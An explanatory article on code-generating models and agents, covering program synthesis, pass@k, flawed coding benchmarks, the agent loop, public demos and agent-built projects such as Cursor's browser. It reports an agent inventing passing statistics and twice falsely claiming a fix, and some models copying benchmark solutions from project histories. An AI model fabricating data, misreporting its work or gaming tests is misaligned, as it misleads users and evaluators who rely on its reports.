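# Building software from plain-language instructions: what code-generating models can make and how autonomous they are

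## What it means to turn a description into a working program

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a few examples, or one sentence from someone who has never written code. The best-known method today uses a code-generating model, which is a language model that writes code from instructions in ordinary language. A language model is a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Code-generating models increasingly run as agents, which repeatedly edit files, run commands, and use the results to choose the next step.

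### Searching for a program, and predicting one

The idea is much older than language models. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, trace it to work on constructive mathematics in 1932. Nearly all the older methods rely on search. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, also uses search to distinguish a synthesizer from an ordinary compiler, though the distinction is blurry. A compiler translates code by fixed rules, while a synthesizer looks through possible programs for one that meets the requirements.

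A simple example is a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. A formal specification would require the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The user also supplies a small grammar of allowed pieces, such as x, y, addition, comparison and if-then-else. A generator proposes a candidate, such as "x", and a checker looks for an input where it fails. The checker finds x = 1, y = 2, so the generator's next candidate must handle that input too. Eventually the generator proposes "if x ≤ y then y, else x", the checker finds no counterexample, and the program is correct for every possible input.

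That guarantee is useful but hard to obtain. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani and colleagues mention a leading system of the time that could search a space of 10^79 programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine for fingerprinting files, would mean searching a space of 10^5943. Writing the formal specification is also often as hard as writing the program.

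A user can also specify a program by giving examples instead of a description. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, takes an example like "John Smith" → "Smith, J." and generates a small program to fill in the rest of the column. But Gulwani and colleagues point out that millions of programs may fit that one example, and most of them do something the user didn't want.

A language model uses neither a formal specification nor a systematic search. Given a function's name and an English description, it generates a likely continuation piece by piece, which may be code that does what the description asks. This method can be applied to any request in any common programming language, which no search-based system could manage. But a likely continuation isn't necessarily correct, and the model doesn't prove that it is, so a person or a program has to run the code to check it.

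### What a one-line request leaves open

Consider the request "make a to-do list site with accounts". Here are some of the things it does not settle:

- whether a new user must confirm an email address, and what happens after a forgotten password
- whether lists are private, or whether two people can share one
- what happens when the same task is open in two browser tabs and both change it
- whether deleting an account deletes its tasks
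- how the site stores passwords, and where the data lives
- whether it has to work on a phone, or for ten thousand people at once

A human developer would ask about a few of these details and settle the rest by convention. A model has to do the same, and the user will notice only the guesses that show up on the screen. For example, a to-do list site with accounts can match the literal description and still let anyone read a stranger's list by changing a number in the address bar.

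Solar-Lezama notes that choosing well among the programs that fit a partial specification can decide whether a system is useful at all, even if one might say that the user who gave it has no right to complain. A deeper problem is that users often do not imagine the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer, as Gulwani and colleagues observe.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the gap between a short description and a full set of requirements. The researchers wrote a full requirements document for each of 480 real open-source projects, averaging 6,764 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They then cut each document down to the kind of brief a product manager might write, averaging 276 tokens. Agents worked from the short version and could ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user who had the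 missing requirements. The best model passed 38.2% of the test cases.

Both the vague request and the model seem to contribute to this. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, four of the six models did best with the full document. Peng and colleagues also tried attaching all the recoverable answers to the vague request before the agent started, so that it had nothing left to ask. Those four models still did worse with the information in scattered pieces than with the full document, which presented it in order.

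In "vibe coding", people describe what they want, accept the code without reading it, and paste any error messages back to the model until the program works. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 with throwaway weekend projects in mind, but people now use it much more widely. The code is often the only record of how the model filled in details the description left out, so people who don't read it may not know what those details are.

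### Codex, HumanEval and pass@k

Modern work on code generation began with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex. Codex was a version of the language model GPT-3 trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their work. (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent, discussed below.) The most ambitious example in OpenAI's demonstrations at the time was a small browser game, but the tasks used to measure its performance were much smaller.

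To test Codex, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each one gives the model the first line of a function and a description in English, and the model has to write the rest. Automatic tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, check whether the result works. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already contained solutions to many existing puzzles. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% when it got 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass.

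Those last two figures are the same model on the same problems. The measure behind them is called pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it for a problem, generate n attempts, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the picks with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

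Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 21 of them are all failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 92%. (Plugging the 30% into 1 − 0.7^5 looks like a reasonable shortcut, but it gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues show that this way of estimating is biased.)

The same ten attempts can also answer the opposite question, how often *every* attempt in a pick would pass:

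| Attempts picked (k) | At least one passes | All pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 7% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% |

A model that can produce a working solution may not do so reliably, and the same data can make it look great by the first standard and terrible by the second. Someone who runs a prompt five times and posts the best result has shown at most that the model can produce a working solution.

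Somebody also has to know which attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k attempts, picked by an oracle that has the tests. For a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, the oracle found a working answer among 100 attempts for 77.5% of problems. When the team instead picked the attempt the model had given the highest average probability, the figure dropped to 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts therefore came from having a way to check them.

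Better models have not closed the gap. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a test from November 2026 in which the technology publication VentureBeat planted five bugs in a real project of about 8,400 lines. Each model got three tries per bug. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models, passed 10 of its 15 tries. It passed all three tries on the easiest bug, none on the hardest, and seven of nine on the other three. It therefore fixed at least one bug on some tries but not on others, working from the same bug report. The test is too small for the exact rate to mean much, but it shows that a model that can fix a bug may not fix it every time.

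### From repairing projects to building them

Programmers mostly change existing software, and writing one short function is a small part of their work. *SWE-bench* (2023) shifted testing to this kind of change, using 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model gets a report and the project as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else broke. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

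That number is now out of date. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 of these problems, was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. These scores are from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in which the company announced that it would stop using the test.

OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its older models did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem report never mentions that name. As in the to-do list example, a requirement was left unstated, so a model could fix the problem perfectly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

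The flawed problems come to about 82, or a sixth of the full 500. If they were impossible to solve from the description, a model that hadn't seen the answers could solve at most around 84% of the test, so a slowdown near 80% is not very surprising. A model could score higher if its training data contained the test's solutions or something close to them, which is called contamination. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

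The replacement did not last long either. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from the data company Scale, presented a harder test, with fixes averaging 107 lines across four files. The top score was 23.3% at launch and 80.3% eight months later, according to OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the test. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those points may come from incomplete fixes that passed because the tests checked too little, which was one of the faults OpenAI found. Others may come from cheating. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent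 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The rise from 2% to 80% on repairs to real software is far too big for sloppy answer keys to explain, so the progress is real. But because of these problems, a score near the top of an old test is weak evidence of which model is better.

Developers have since moved to newer tests that leave models more room to improve. When Fable 5.2 launched in November 2026, it scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a table in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. On FrontierCode 2.0, the same two models scored 49.1% and 42.8%. Attention has also shifted from repairs to whole projects, including an experimental operating system that Fable 5.2 built from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

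### The agent loop

The 2021 Codex model wrote its answer in one pass, without receiving the results of running the code. An agent does receive those results, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the simple mechanism behind this in OpenAI's current coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its tools, records what has happened so far, and applies the rules for when to stop. The model only takes in and produces text.

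Here is how a run might go for the to-do list site.

1. **Read the request.** The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's sentence. It sends all of this to the model.
2. **Plan.** The model replies with a request to use a tool. Codex has one for keeping a list of steps, so the first reply might be: set up the database, build the login page, build the list page, test.
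3. **Write files.** The model asks for commands that create the files. The harness carries them out, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back.
4. **Run.** The model asks to start the site and create a test account.
5. **Read the error.** The attempt fails because the database has no table for users. The harness adds the error message to the prompt like any other output.
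6. **Repair.** With that message in front of it, the model asks for a command that creates the table, then tries again. Steps 4 to 6 can repeat many times over.
7. **Stop.** The model writes an ordinary message to the user ("The site is ready") in place of a tool request, and the harness hands control back.

The basic loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the site works. The closing message will be just as positive even if the model never tested logging in with a wrong password.

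The other weak point is memory. The prompt grows with every step, and a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool requests. When the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. On a long job, a detail from the original request only continues to affect the work if the shorter version preserves it.

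Because the harness controls all of this, a test score measures the model and the harness together. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the repair test, and scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the limits on text, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. In the VentureBeat test, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 9 passes to 10 when the limit rose from 70 to 100 tool requests per try, though with so few tries the difference could easily be luck.

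### Four things "autonomous" can mean

The loop above is autonomous in some ways. The word "autonomous" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

One is choosing the goal, which a person has done in every case so far. Even for the operating system, an Anthropic engineer assigned the task.

Agents have clearly advanced beyond the Codex of 2021 in choosing their own steps. They decide which file to open first and which command to run after an error without being told. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a one-sentence request to fix a bug in a login module. The agent might read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a style error and run them once more.

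It is harder to credit agents with checking the result. They do test their own work, but an agent that has misread the request can write tests based on the same misreading, and its program will pass them all. In *ICAE-Bench*, agents could ask for a set of worked examples and check their work against them. The best model overall passed 48.5% of those examples and 35.5% of the extra cases that Peng and colleagues wrote to test boundaries and special conditions.

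Finally, an agent has to recover from errors over a long run. If it got each step right 99% of the time and could never fix a mistake, it would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Agents can complete long projects only because they notice when something has gone wrong and go back to fix it. This works well when the error message points to the cause. But the hardest bug in the VentureBeat test was two bugs, each hiding the other, and none of the four models fixed it on any try.

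## Public demonstrations of websites, games and small apps

Most people have seen what code-generating models can do through demonstrations, in which someone types a request and a website or game appears on the screen. Even an honest demonstration can hide most of the human work behind it. Viewers rarely see the failed attempts or the material the presenter gave the model beforehand.

### Page layouts from GPT-3 (2020)

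In July 2020 Sharif Shameem, co-founder of a start-up called Debuild, posted a video of a tool he had built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The user describes a page, and the tool writes the code for its layout. In one example described by Business Insider, Shameem typed a single sentence asking for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons with the usual labels, and the tool produced a copy of Google's home page. The copy reproduced only the layout and could not run searches.

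GPT-3 had received more than that sentence, though. In a follow-up tweet, which AIhub collected along with other early experiments, Shameem explained that he had first written two samples to show the model what he wanted. He also mentioned some failures, such as tables whose code exceeded a limit of 512 tokens, but he didn't say in either tweet how many descriptions didn't work.

### A game built live with Codex (2021)

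OpenAI introduced Codex in August 2021 with a livestream in which the presenters used it to build a small browser game about dodging boulders. Video Highlight's *OpenAI Codex Live Demo*, an automatic summary of the stream, lists more than a dozen instructions over about twelve minutes. The presenters set the size of the player's figure, made the arrow keys move it, added a boulder, and wrote a message for players who got squashed. The code failed when they asked for the boulder to fall and then reappear at the top, so they tried again and reworded the instruction. From the start, the model's prompt also contained one worked example for Python and two for JavaScript.

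A reporter from The Verge watched OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba build a similar game in a private showing. The figure kept walking off the edge of the screen, so Brockman told Codex to keep checking for this and put the figure back. The reporter suggested "Make sure the person can't exit the page" instead. This worked, but it also squashed the figure flat, and neither Brockman nor Zaremba could explain why. Brockman needed a few more tries to find a wording without the side effect. This is probably the most informative moment in the Codex demonstrations, and it happened because a visitor chose the wording.

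OpenAI acknowledged that Codex often failed. The presenters put its accuracy at 37%, according to *Code using “natural language”*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog. But viewers may remember a finished game better than that number.

OpenAI also released an eight-minute video of the model building a spaceship game with scoring, a tutorial and an objective. PC Gamer's *This AI tries to code whatever you tell it to, even videogames* reported no manual intervention in the video, though the writer fully expected that OpenAI had arranged the demonstration to avoid the model's weaknesses. An outside user made a crude version of the arcade game Breakout in minutes, but the writer noticed a few small manual corrections.

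### GPT-4 and the joke website (2023)

At the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, Brockman photographed a page of his notebook and asked the model to turn it into a website. The drawing was a box titled "My Joke Website", where a visitor could click to reveal a punchline, according to The Build. Semafor's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* reported that GPT-4 returned a page in HTML and JavaScript. The model wrote the code from one photo and one request, and Brockman then copied it by hand into CodePen, an online editor that runs web pages.

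Nobody outside OpenAI could check the result at that point, because the company had not yet opened image input to the public. The writer of CodePen's blog wanted to try a sketch but couldn't, and instead asked GPT-4 for a button that opens a random Wikipedia page, which worked well.

Once image input became available, a developer repeated OpenAI's launch demonstration with a different sketch, of a landing page. 80 Level's *ChatGPT can now turn a rough sketch into a website landing page* reports that the first attempt came close, with some elements slightly out of position. This is better evidence than the launch demonstration because OpenAI chose neither the sketch nor the developer.

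### Devin and the Upwork job (2024)

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser. Wu (2024) claimed in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could do engineering tasks that involve thousands of decisions. In its launch tweet, Cognition (2024) said Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The company also reported a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, about seven times the previous best for a model working without help.

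One promotional video showed Devin working on an Upwork job. 80 Level's *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying* reported that, about a month later, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs examined the video in detail and accused Cognition of lying about what it showed. The engineer said the customer had asked for instructions on running an existing program on a rented cloud server, but Devin wrote and repaired unnecessary code when running a couple of existing scripts would have been enough. Timestamps in the chat stretched over many hours and into the next day, although the video made the work look quick. The engineer took about half an hour to do the job the customer had asked for.

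If that account is right, the video showed an agent doing real work, but on the wrong task. Viewers saw a long plan with the boxes ticked off, and few would have looked up the original job posting. This doesn't affect Devin's SWE-bench score, which comes from a fixed set of problems. Devin failed about 86% of those problems, which the video could hardly convey.

People who tried Devin themselves had mixed results. In hamel.dev's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, the early experiments went well, and one tester built a planet tracker entirely from a phone. When the group gave Devin more work, tasks that looked simple often took days, and Devin got stuck in dead ends or produced code too complicated to use. According to Anthropic's profile of Cognition's founders, Devin's customers now include Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army, but that doesn't show whether the 2024 video was accurate.

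### Single prompts and very large ones (2025–2026)

In early 2025 the journalist Kevin Roose built a hot tub maintenance app for Casey Newton, his podcast co-host. Newton writes in Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* that he abandoned the app in frustration after a few days, but changed his mind about coding agents almost a year later. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that in November 2025 coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. He credits Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, though he considers them only modest improvements as models.

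By July 2026, a reporter could get a useful tool from one request. Stephen Council of Business Insider wanted a clipboard that could hold several pieces of text at once, so he described it to OpenAI's Codex agent in 190 words, without writing any code. In five minutes and 26 seconds, Codex built an app with nine copy-and-paste slots and a menu-bar icon showing their contents, according to News Anyway's *OpenAI Codex Vibe Coding Builds a Custom Clipboard App* (2026). His description was fairly detailed for such a small app, though, and it is unclear from the article whether the app will still work after the next macOS update.

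OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises websites and games made "directly from a prompt". The demonstrations included a 3D game that the model built without handing back control between steps, according to AI Central's *Convergent Evolution*. According to a footnote on the launch page, the clips are edited excerpts and the times are for the particular runs in the demonstrations. The page gives dozens of benchmark scores, but not the number of games OpenAI generated to get its clips. The company's gallery, *Showcase projects*, has the same limitation, since OpenAI picked everything in it, including a terrarium, a crossword tool, a room planner and many other small projects.

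Reviewers with no product to launch give more detailed accounts. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, describes a broken web service that friends were using. He sent Astra the message "down, please fix" from his phone, and an hour later a friend told him it was working again. The problem wasn't staged and Shumer sent only one message, but one anecdote can't show how often this would work.

Shumer's showpieces, a simulated civilization and part of a New York in the style of Grand Theft Auto, needed much more setup. He used one agent to coordinate the project and another to write the code, with further agents as needed. The runs used enormous numbers of tokens, and the city was still unfinished. He warns that long projects can stop improving unless the user sets them up very carefully. Although he is enthusiastic about Astra, he "still wouldn't call long-running autonomy solved".

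The team at the newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens. It replaced four paid software tools, redesigned a personal website, and made what it calls an "incomplete but functional" replacement for GitHub and the web host Vercel. Very few readers could repeat this. At OpenAI's list price of $10 per million input tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $200,000, though text that an agent rereads is much cheaper. The team says it wrote about Astra rather than a rival because OpenAI gave the most generous trial limits.

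### Twelve agents add one enemy to a Mario clone

Demonstrations by different companies are hard to compare because each company picks its own task. Steyer (2026) gave twelve agents the same task in *Loop Engineering with Super Mario and Twelve AI Coding Agents*, an article on the site of the consultancy ANGULARarchitects. The agents started with a small Super Mario clone that had one type of enemy. They had to make Mario bounce off enemies and add a second type, the Koopa Troopa, which hides in its shell when Mario jumps on it and can then slide along and kill things.

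Each agent got two written tickets with acceptance criteria and answers to clarifying questions that a language model had generated in advance. The same harness then took every agent through planning, writing, reviewing and merging the code. Steyer read all the changes, ran the tests and played the level. If an agent's work had bugs, the agent got one more ticket and one more run, unless the only fault was a wrong picture.

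All twelve ended up with a working enemy, four on the first run and eight after the fix ticket. These are some of the results, with costs at list prices:

| Model | Cost | Time | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.21 | 21 min | needed the fix ticket |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Low) | $2.26 | 7 min | needed the fix ticket |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.64 | 25 min | Mario couldn't kick a resting shell by jumping on it |
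| Grok 4.5 | $2.88 | 16 min | wrong picture only |
| Composer 2.5 | $6.12 | 33 min | Mario could jump forever |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25.07 | 72 min | wrong picture only |
| Claude Fable 5 | $34.29 | 67 min | none |

The pictures were the hardest part. The agents had to find the green Koopa in an image file containing many characters. Eleven of the twelve picked the wrong one, and in one version a fish walked along the ground.

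The most common movement bug was a "moonwalk", in which the Koopa moved right while facing left. No agent's tests detected it, and Steyer noticed only because he played the game. The tickets didn't specify which way the enemy should face. They instructed agents to use the existing enemy as a model, but that enemy looks the same from both sides and so never needs to turn round. The tickets did specify that holding down the jump key must not cause repeated jumps, and eleven agents got that right.

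The code varied much more than the games did. One agent wrote a single function of 110 lines, while others divided the work into short, well-named steps. When Steyer gave the weakest agent explicit rules about structure, its code score rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. The scores came from an AI judge that didn't know which model had written the code. But the rules included nothing about testing, and the share of the new code covered by the agent's tests fell from 38% to 31%.

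Each agent had only one run, on one small game, so the test has no statistical weight, as Steyer himself warns, and a second run could easily reorder the table. The table also ranks complete products, each with its vendor's own harness, rather than models alone. The shared "moonwalk" is a bit more convincing than the ranking, because many agents made the same mistake independently and the tickets offer a clear explanation.

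CircleCI's *What snake games have taught us about shipping with AI agents* describes a smaller experiment in which ten agents each built a playable snake game, passed their own tests and reported that they had finished. Five of them received results from the project's automatic checks while working, and all five passed those checks at the end. Only one of the other five did, though with five runs in each group the exact proportions mean little. CircleCI sells this kind of checking, and the fault it found, single quotation marks where the project's style rules required double ones, does not affect play. But playing the games and reading the agents' reports would not have shown which code the project would accept.

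### Why small sites and games are favourable cases

Snake, Breakout, to-do lists and landing pages are standard exercises for people learning to program, so the public code that models learn from is full of them. A model asked for one of these programs has seen a great many near-copies of the answer. The Mario results fit this explanation: the agents could all produce the behaviour of a famous enemy, but most failed to find the right picture in one particular file. (They may also just be bad at looking at pictures. One experiment can't separate the two.)

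Many faults also don't show on screen. In a TechTarget example from January 2026, a developer asked an agent for a chart of the Premier League's top ten goalscorers. After the developer approved the agent's written requirements, it wrote the app in under a minute, and the app soon displayed the correct chart. The developer then asked for each player's percentage of completed passes. The data service didn't offer that statistic, so the agent made up all the values and wrote them into the code. The app displayed these numbers, and the developer found out they were invented only by reading the code.

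An early version of the app, which showed invented numbers, would already have made an excellent video demonstration. Finishing the app with real data took more than a dozen human messages, and the agent twice reported that it had fixed the chart when it hadn't. The whole job still took under 45 minutes, compared with an estimated full working day by hand.

A loose request is also much easier to satisfy than a customer's requirements, such as those in the disputed Upwork job. Almost anything with a ship and some stars satisfies "make a space game", and if the ship drifts strangely, viewers may assume that the physics is intentional. The model picks a version it can build, and no written requirement calls for a different one.

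People watching a demonstration judge for themselves whether the software works, usually after about a minute and without touching the keyboard. Agents can now prepare the demonstration too. In Register Spill's *Joy & Curiosity #99* (2026), a developer told an agent to test an application from end to end and prove that it worked. Thirty minutes later, the agent delivered a 47-second video of itself clicking through everything it had built. The video is useful evidence that the actions it shows work, but the agent chose which actions to perform.

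### What demonstrations revealed before the tests did

Demonstrations can still be useful early evidence of what a model can do. Shameem's page layouts appeared a year before HumanEval, when there was no standard test of whether a language model could write code from a description. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for programming. On the 2021 livestream, the presenters said that the model's crude coding ability had inspired people, and that the company then decided to build a model specifically for code.

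The successes also showed real ability. A model without any ability to write web pages could not have produced a copy of Google's home page from a one-sentence description, however many times Shameem tried.

Many of the smaller demonstrations are now easy to check. In 2021 people had to join a waiting list to try Codex, and in 2023 they had to wait for image input. Today anyone with a subscription can ask for a snake game or a clipboard tool, change the request, and try to break the result. This removes much of the doubt about whether demonstrations of small programs were edited or selected. More doubt remains about the unfinished New York demonstration, because it took a specially arranged team of agents and a huge token budget.

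## Browsers, compilers and other large projects built by agents

Browsers and compilers are among the hardest programs to write, and teams of specialists spend years on them. In early 2026, one company used a group of agents to build a browser, and another used a group to build a compiler. Both published the source code, so outsiders could compile, run and read it instead of relying on a video. But the companies chose the projects and wrote the first accounts of them.

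### FastRender, a browser from Cursor's agents

Cursor is a start-up that sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin, one of its engineers, described an experiment in which agents had to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reported that hundreds of agents worked at the same time for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Some planned the work, and others carried it out.

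*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the announcement by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, got over 6 million views. Truell wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had needed no human intervention for a week. He also called the result "very very far from production software". The Hans India's *AI Builds a Web Browser in a Week* quotes the claims that the project had more than 3 million lines of code and that its rendering engine was written from scratch and included a custom virtual machine for JavaScript. A rendering engine turns a web page's code into the picture on the screen, and JavaScript is the language that makes pages interactive.

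The first dispute was over whether the browser worked at all. Two days after Lin's post, a blogger tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the project had no build instructions and that its automatic checks were failing. The blogger then went back through the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly.

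Cursor had deliberately accepted some errors. Lin explains in a follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that requiring every commit to be perfect slowed the system drastically, because many agents would try to fix the same small error and interfere with each other's changes. So Cursor let agents commit code with minor errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them. At the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits took only six minutes. This makes the blogger's finding less damning than it sounds, but Cursor could still have published a version that compiled.

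Lin told critics on Hacker News that the system can leave the code incomplete for a while, and he uploaded a newer snapshot that fixed the build. On January 19, Simon Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. His post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon floating near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, with a quotation mark repeated where it shouldn't be. He considered the results very impressive, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine.

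It is less clear who repaired the build. Another forum user asked wilsonzlin whether the repair came from an agent working alone, an agent under his direction, or a person. Other users looked through the commits and found that Cursor's agent was at least somewhat involved, but that the recent fixes came from several user names. The names don't prove that a person wrote the fixes, but they do make the browser Willison ran weaker evidence of unaided work than the version that wouldn't compile.

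#### A week without human help

This claim seems accurate for a single run. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the engineer, Willison (2026) reports that once the system had started, nobody could steer it, only stop it. About 2,000 agents ran at the peak, about 300 per machine, and the project accumulated nearly 30,000 commits.

But the project took about three weeks, and between runs Lin looked at what had gone wrong and rewrote the instructions. He gives several examples in his follow-up post. An early instruction to implement the web's specifications was so vague that agents went deep into obscure features. He had thought it obvious that a browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents balanced speed against other goals only after he added explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Agents also wrote code that leaked memory or froze, which a person would have noticed,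 so Cursor gave the system tools to recover from these failures.

The first simple version of the browser, without JavaScript, had an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser. Lin blames the specification, and a better one would have prevented the problem. But the agents kept building, whereas a human team would probably have raised the problem before writing hundreds of thousands of lines.

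#### From scratch

The project used a lot of other people's code. According to a commenter in the discussion with wilsonzlin, it used parts of Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, to split HTML into pieces and match style rules to page elements. It also used the Taffy library for two of the main ways of arranging items on a page. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because other agents hadn't finished the project's own engine and it needed one in the meantime.

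The "custom" JavaScript engine also built on human work. According to wilsonzlin, it was being developed inside a copy of his own earlier JavaScript project. When he showed the browser to Willison, an agent had disabled JavaScript because the engine wasn't ready.

Lin agreed that agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and began removing them. He suggested that "from scratch" could reasonably allow any library that other major browsers also use. He denied that the agents had only glued libraries together, and said they had written the page structure, most of the layout methods, the text handling and the drawing system. The commenter who had looked at how the project used Servo broadly agreed. A later run began with a list of forbidden libraries, which Lin says corrected the problem. The browser has a large amount of new code and some important borrowed parts, and is still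 much more than anyone had built with agents before.

#### One million lines or three

The published line counts differ by a factor of three. Lin wrote "over 1 million", and Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, gives about 1.6 million. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying 1.3 million in six days. The highest count, 3.16 million, covers all the published project's files in Rust, the programming language the agents used. Buntz explains that this total includes third-party code copied into the project, test material and the agents' scratch folders.

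The largest line count, 3.16 million, is therefore a poor measure of how much of the browser the agents wrote. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) equates the code with 110 person-years of work. Buntz ties that estimate to all 3.16 million lines, so it probably counts libraries that people wrote as the agents' work.

The cost is even harder to determine. Software Improvement Group repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, or several million dollars, without giving its source, while Lin says only "trillions". A screenshot in Willison's interview allows a rough check. It shows that one machine, with 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress, had taken in 12.9 billion tokens over 46 hours. At the same rate per agent, 2,000 agents working for a full week would take in about 0.8 trillion. There were other runs, so a total in the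 trillions is plausible, but 20 trillion looks high.

#### What a browser engineer found in the code

The harshest criticism came from Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo. Buntz quotes him calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti" with a design that could never support a real web engine. Terzian described at least one specific fault in a post under the name polyglotfacto.

A browser works through a queue of tasks, such as responding to a click. After each task, it has to finish a second queue of small follow-up jobs before starting the next task. In the HTML standard, redrawing the page is itself a task, so the browser has to finish the follow-up jobs after that too. The agents' design document instead treated redrawing as a separate step that happens after a task and its follow-up jobs. An engine that makes this mistake can run a page's code in the wrong order.

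The agents had the standard, because Lin had put copies of the main web specifications in the project, and the code is full of comments that refer to them. The agents also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of faulty code. Neither check would catch Terzian's example, because the code compiles and a page with JavaScript switched off looks the same either way.

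Terzian isn't neutral, since he works on another engine and invited Cursor to contact him. He conceded that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but he thinks people have to design the software at every level, with agents filling in features that follow an established pattern and an expert reviewing the results. FastRender can't show whether he is right that unsupervised agents will never manage it. Lin reports that in a later run the agents split the whole project into separate modules, which left it badly broken, but had it converging on working code again within a few days. That is some evidence that agents can repair a bad structure when someone tells them to.

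Software Improvement Group's measurements are consistent with Terzian's complaint. The firm's tool gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as the same change in a well-built system. It sells this kind of analysis, and it measured how the code is organised without testing how well the browser displays pages. Still, code that is hard to change is a problem for FastRender because most of the browser has yet to be built.

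### Claude's C compiler

The second project had a much narrower goal and much better tests. A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The standard free one is GCC, which thousands of people have worked on since 1987. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a new C compiler in two weeks. He put the cost at just under $20,000 for 100,000 lines of Rust, or about 20 cents a line.

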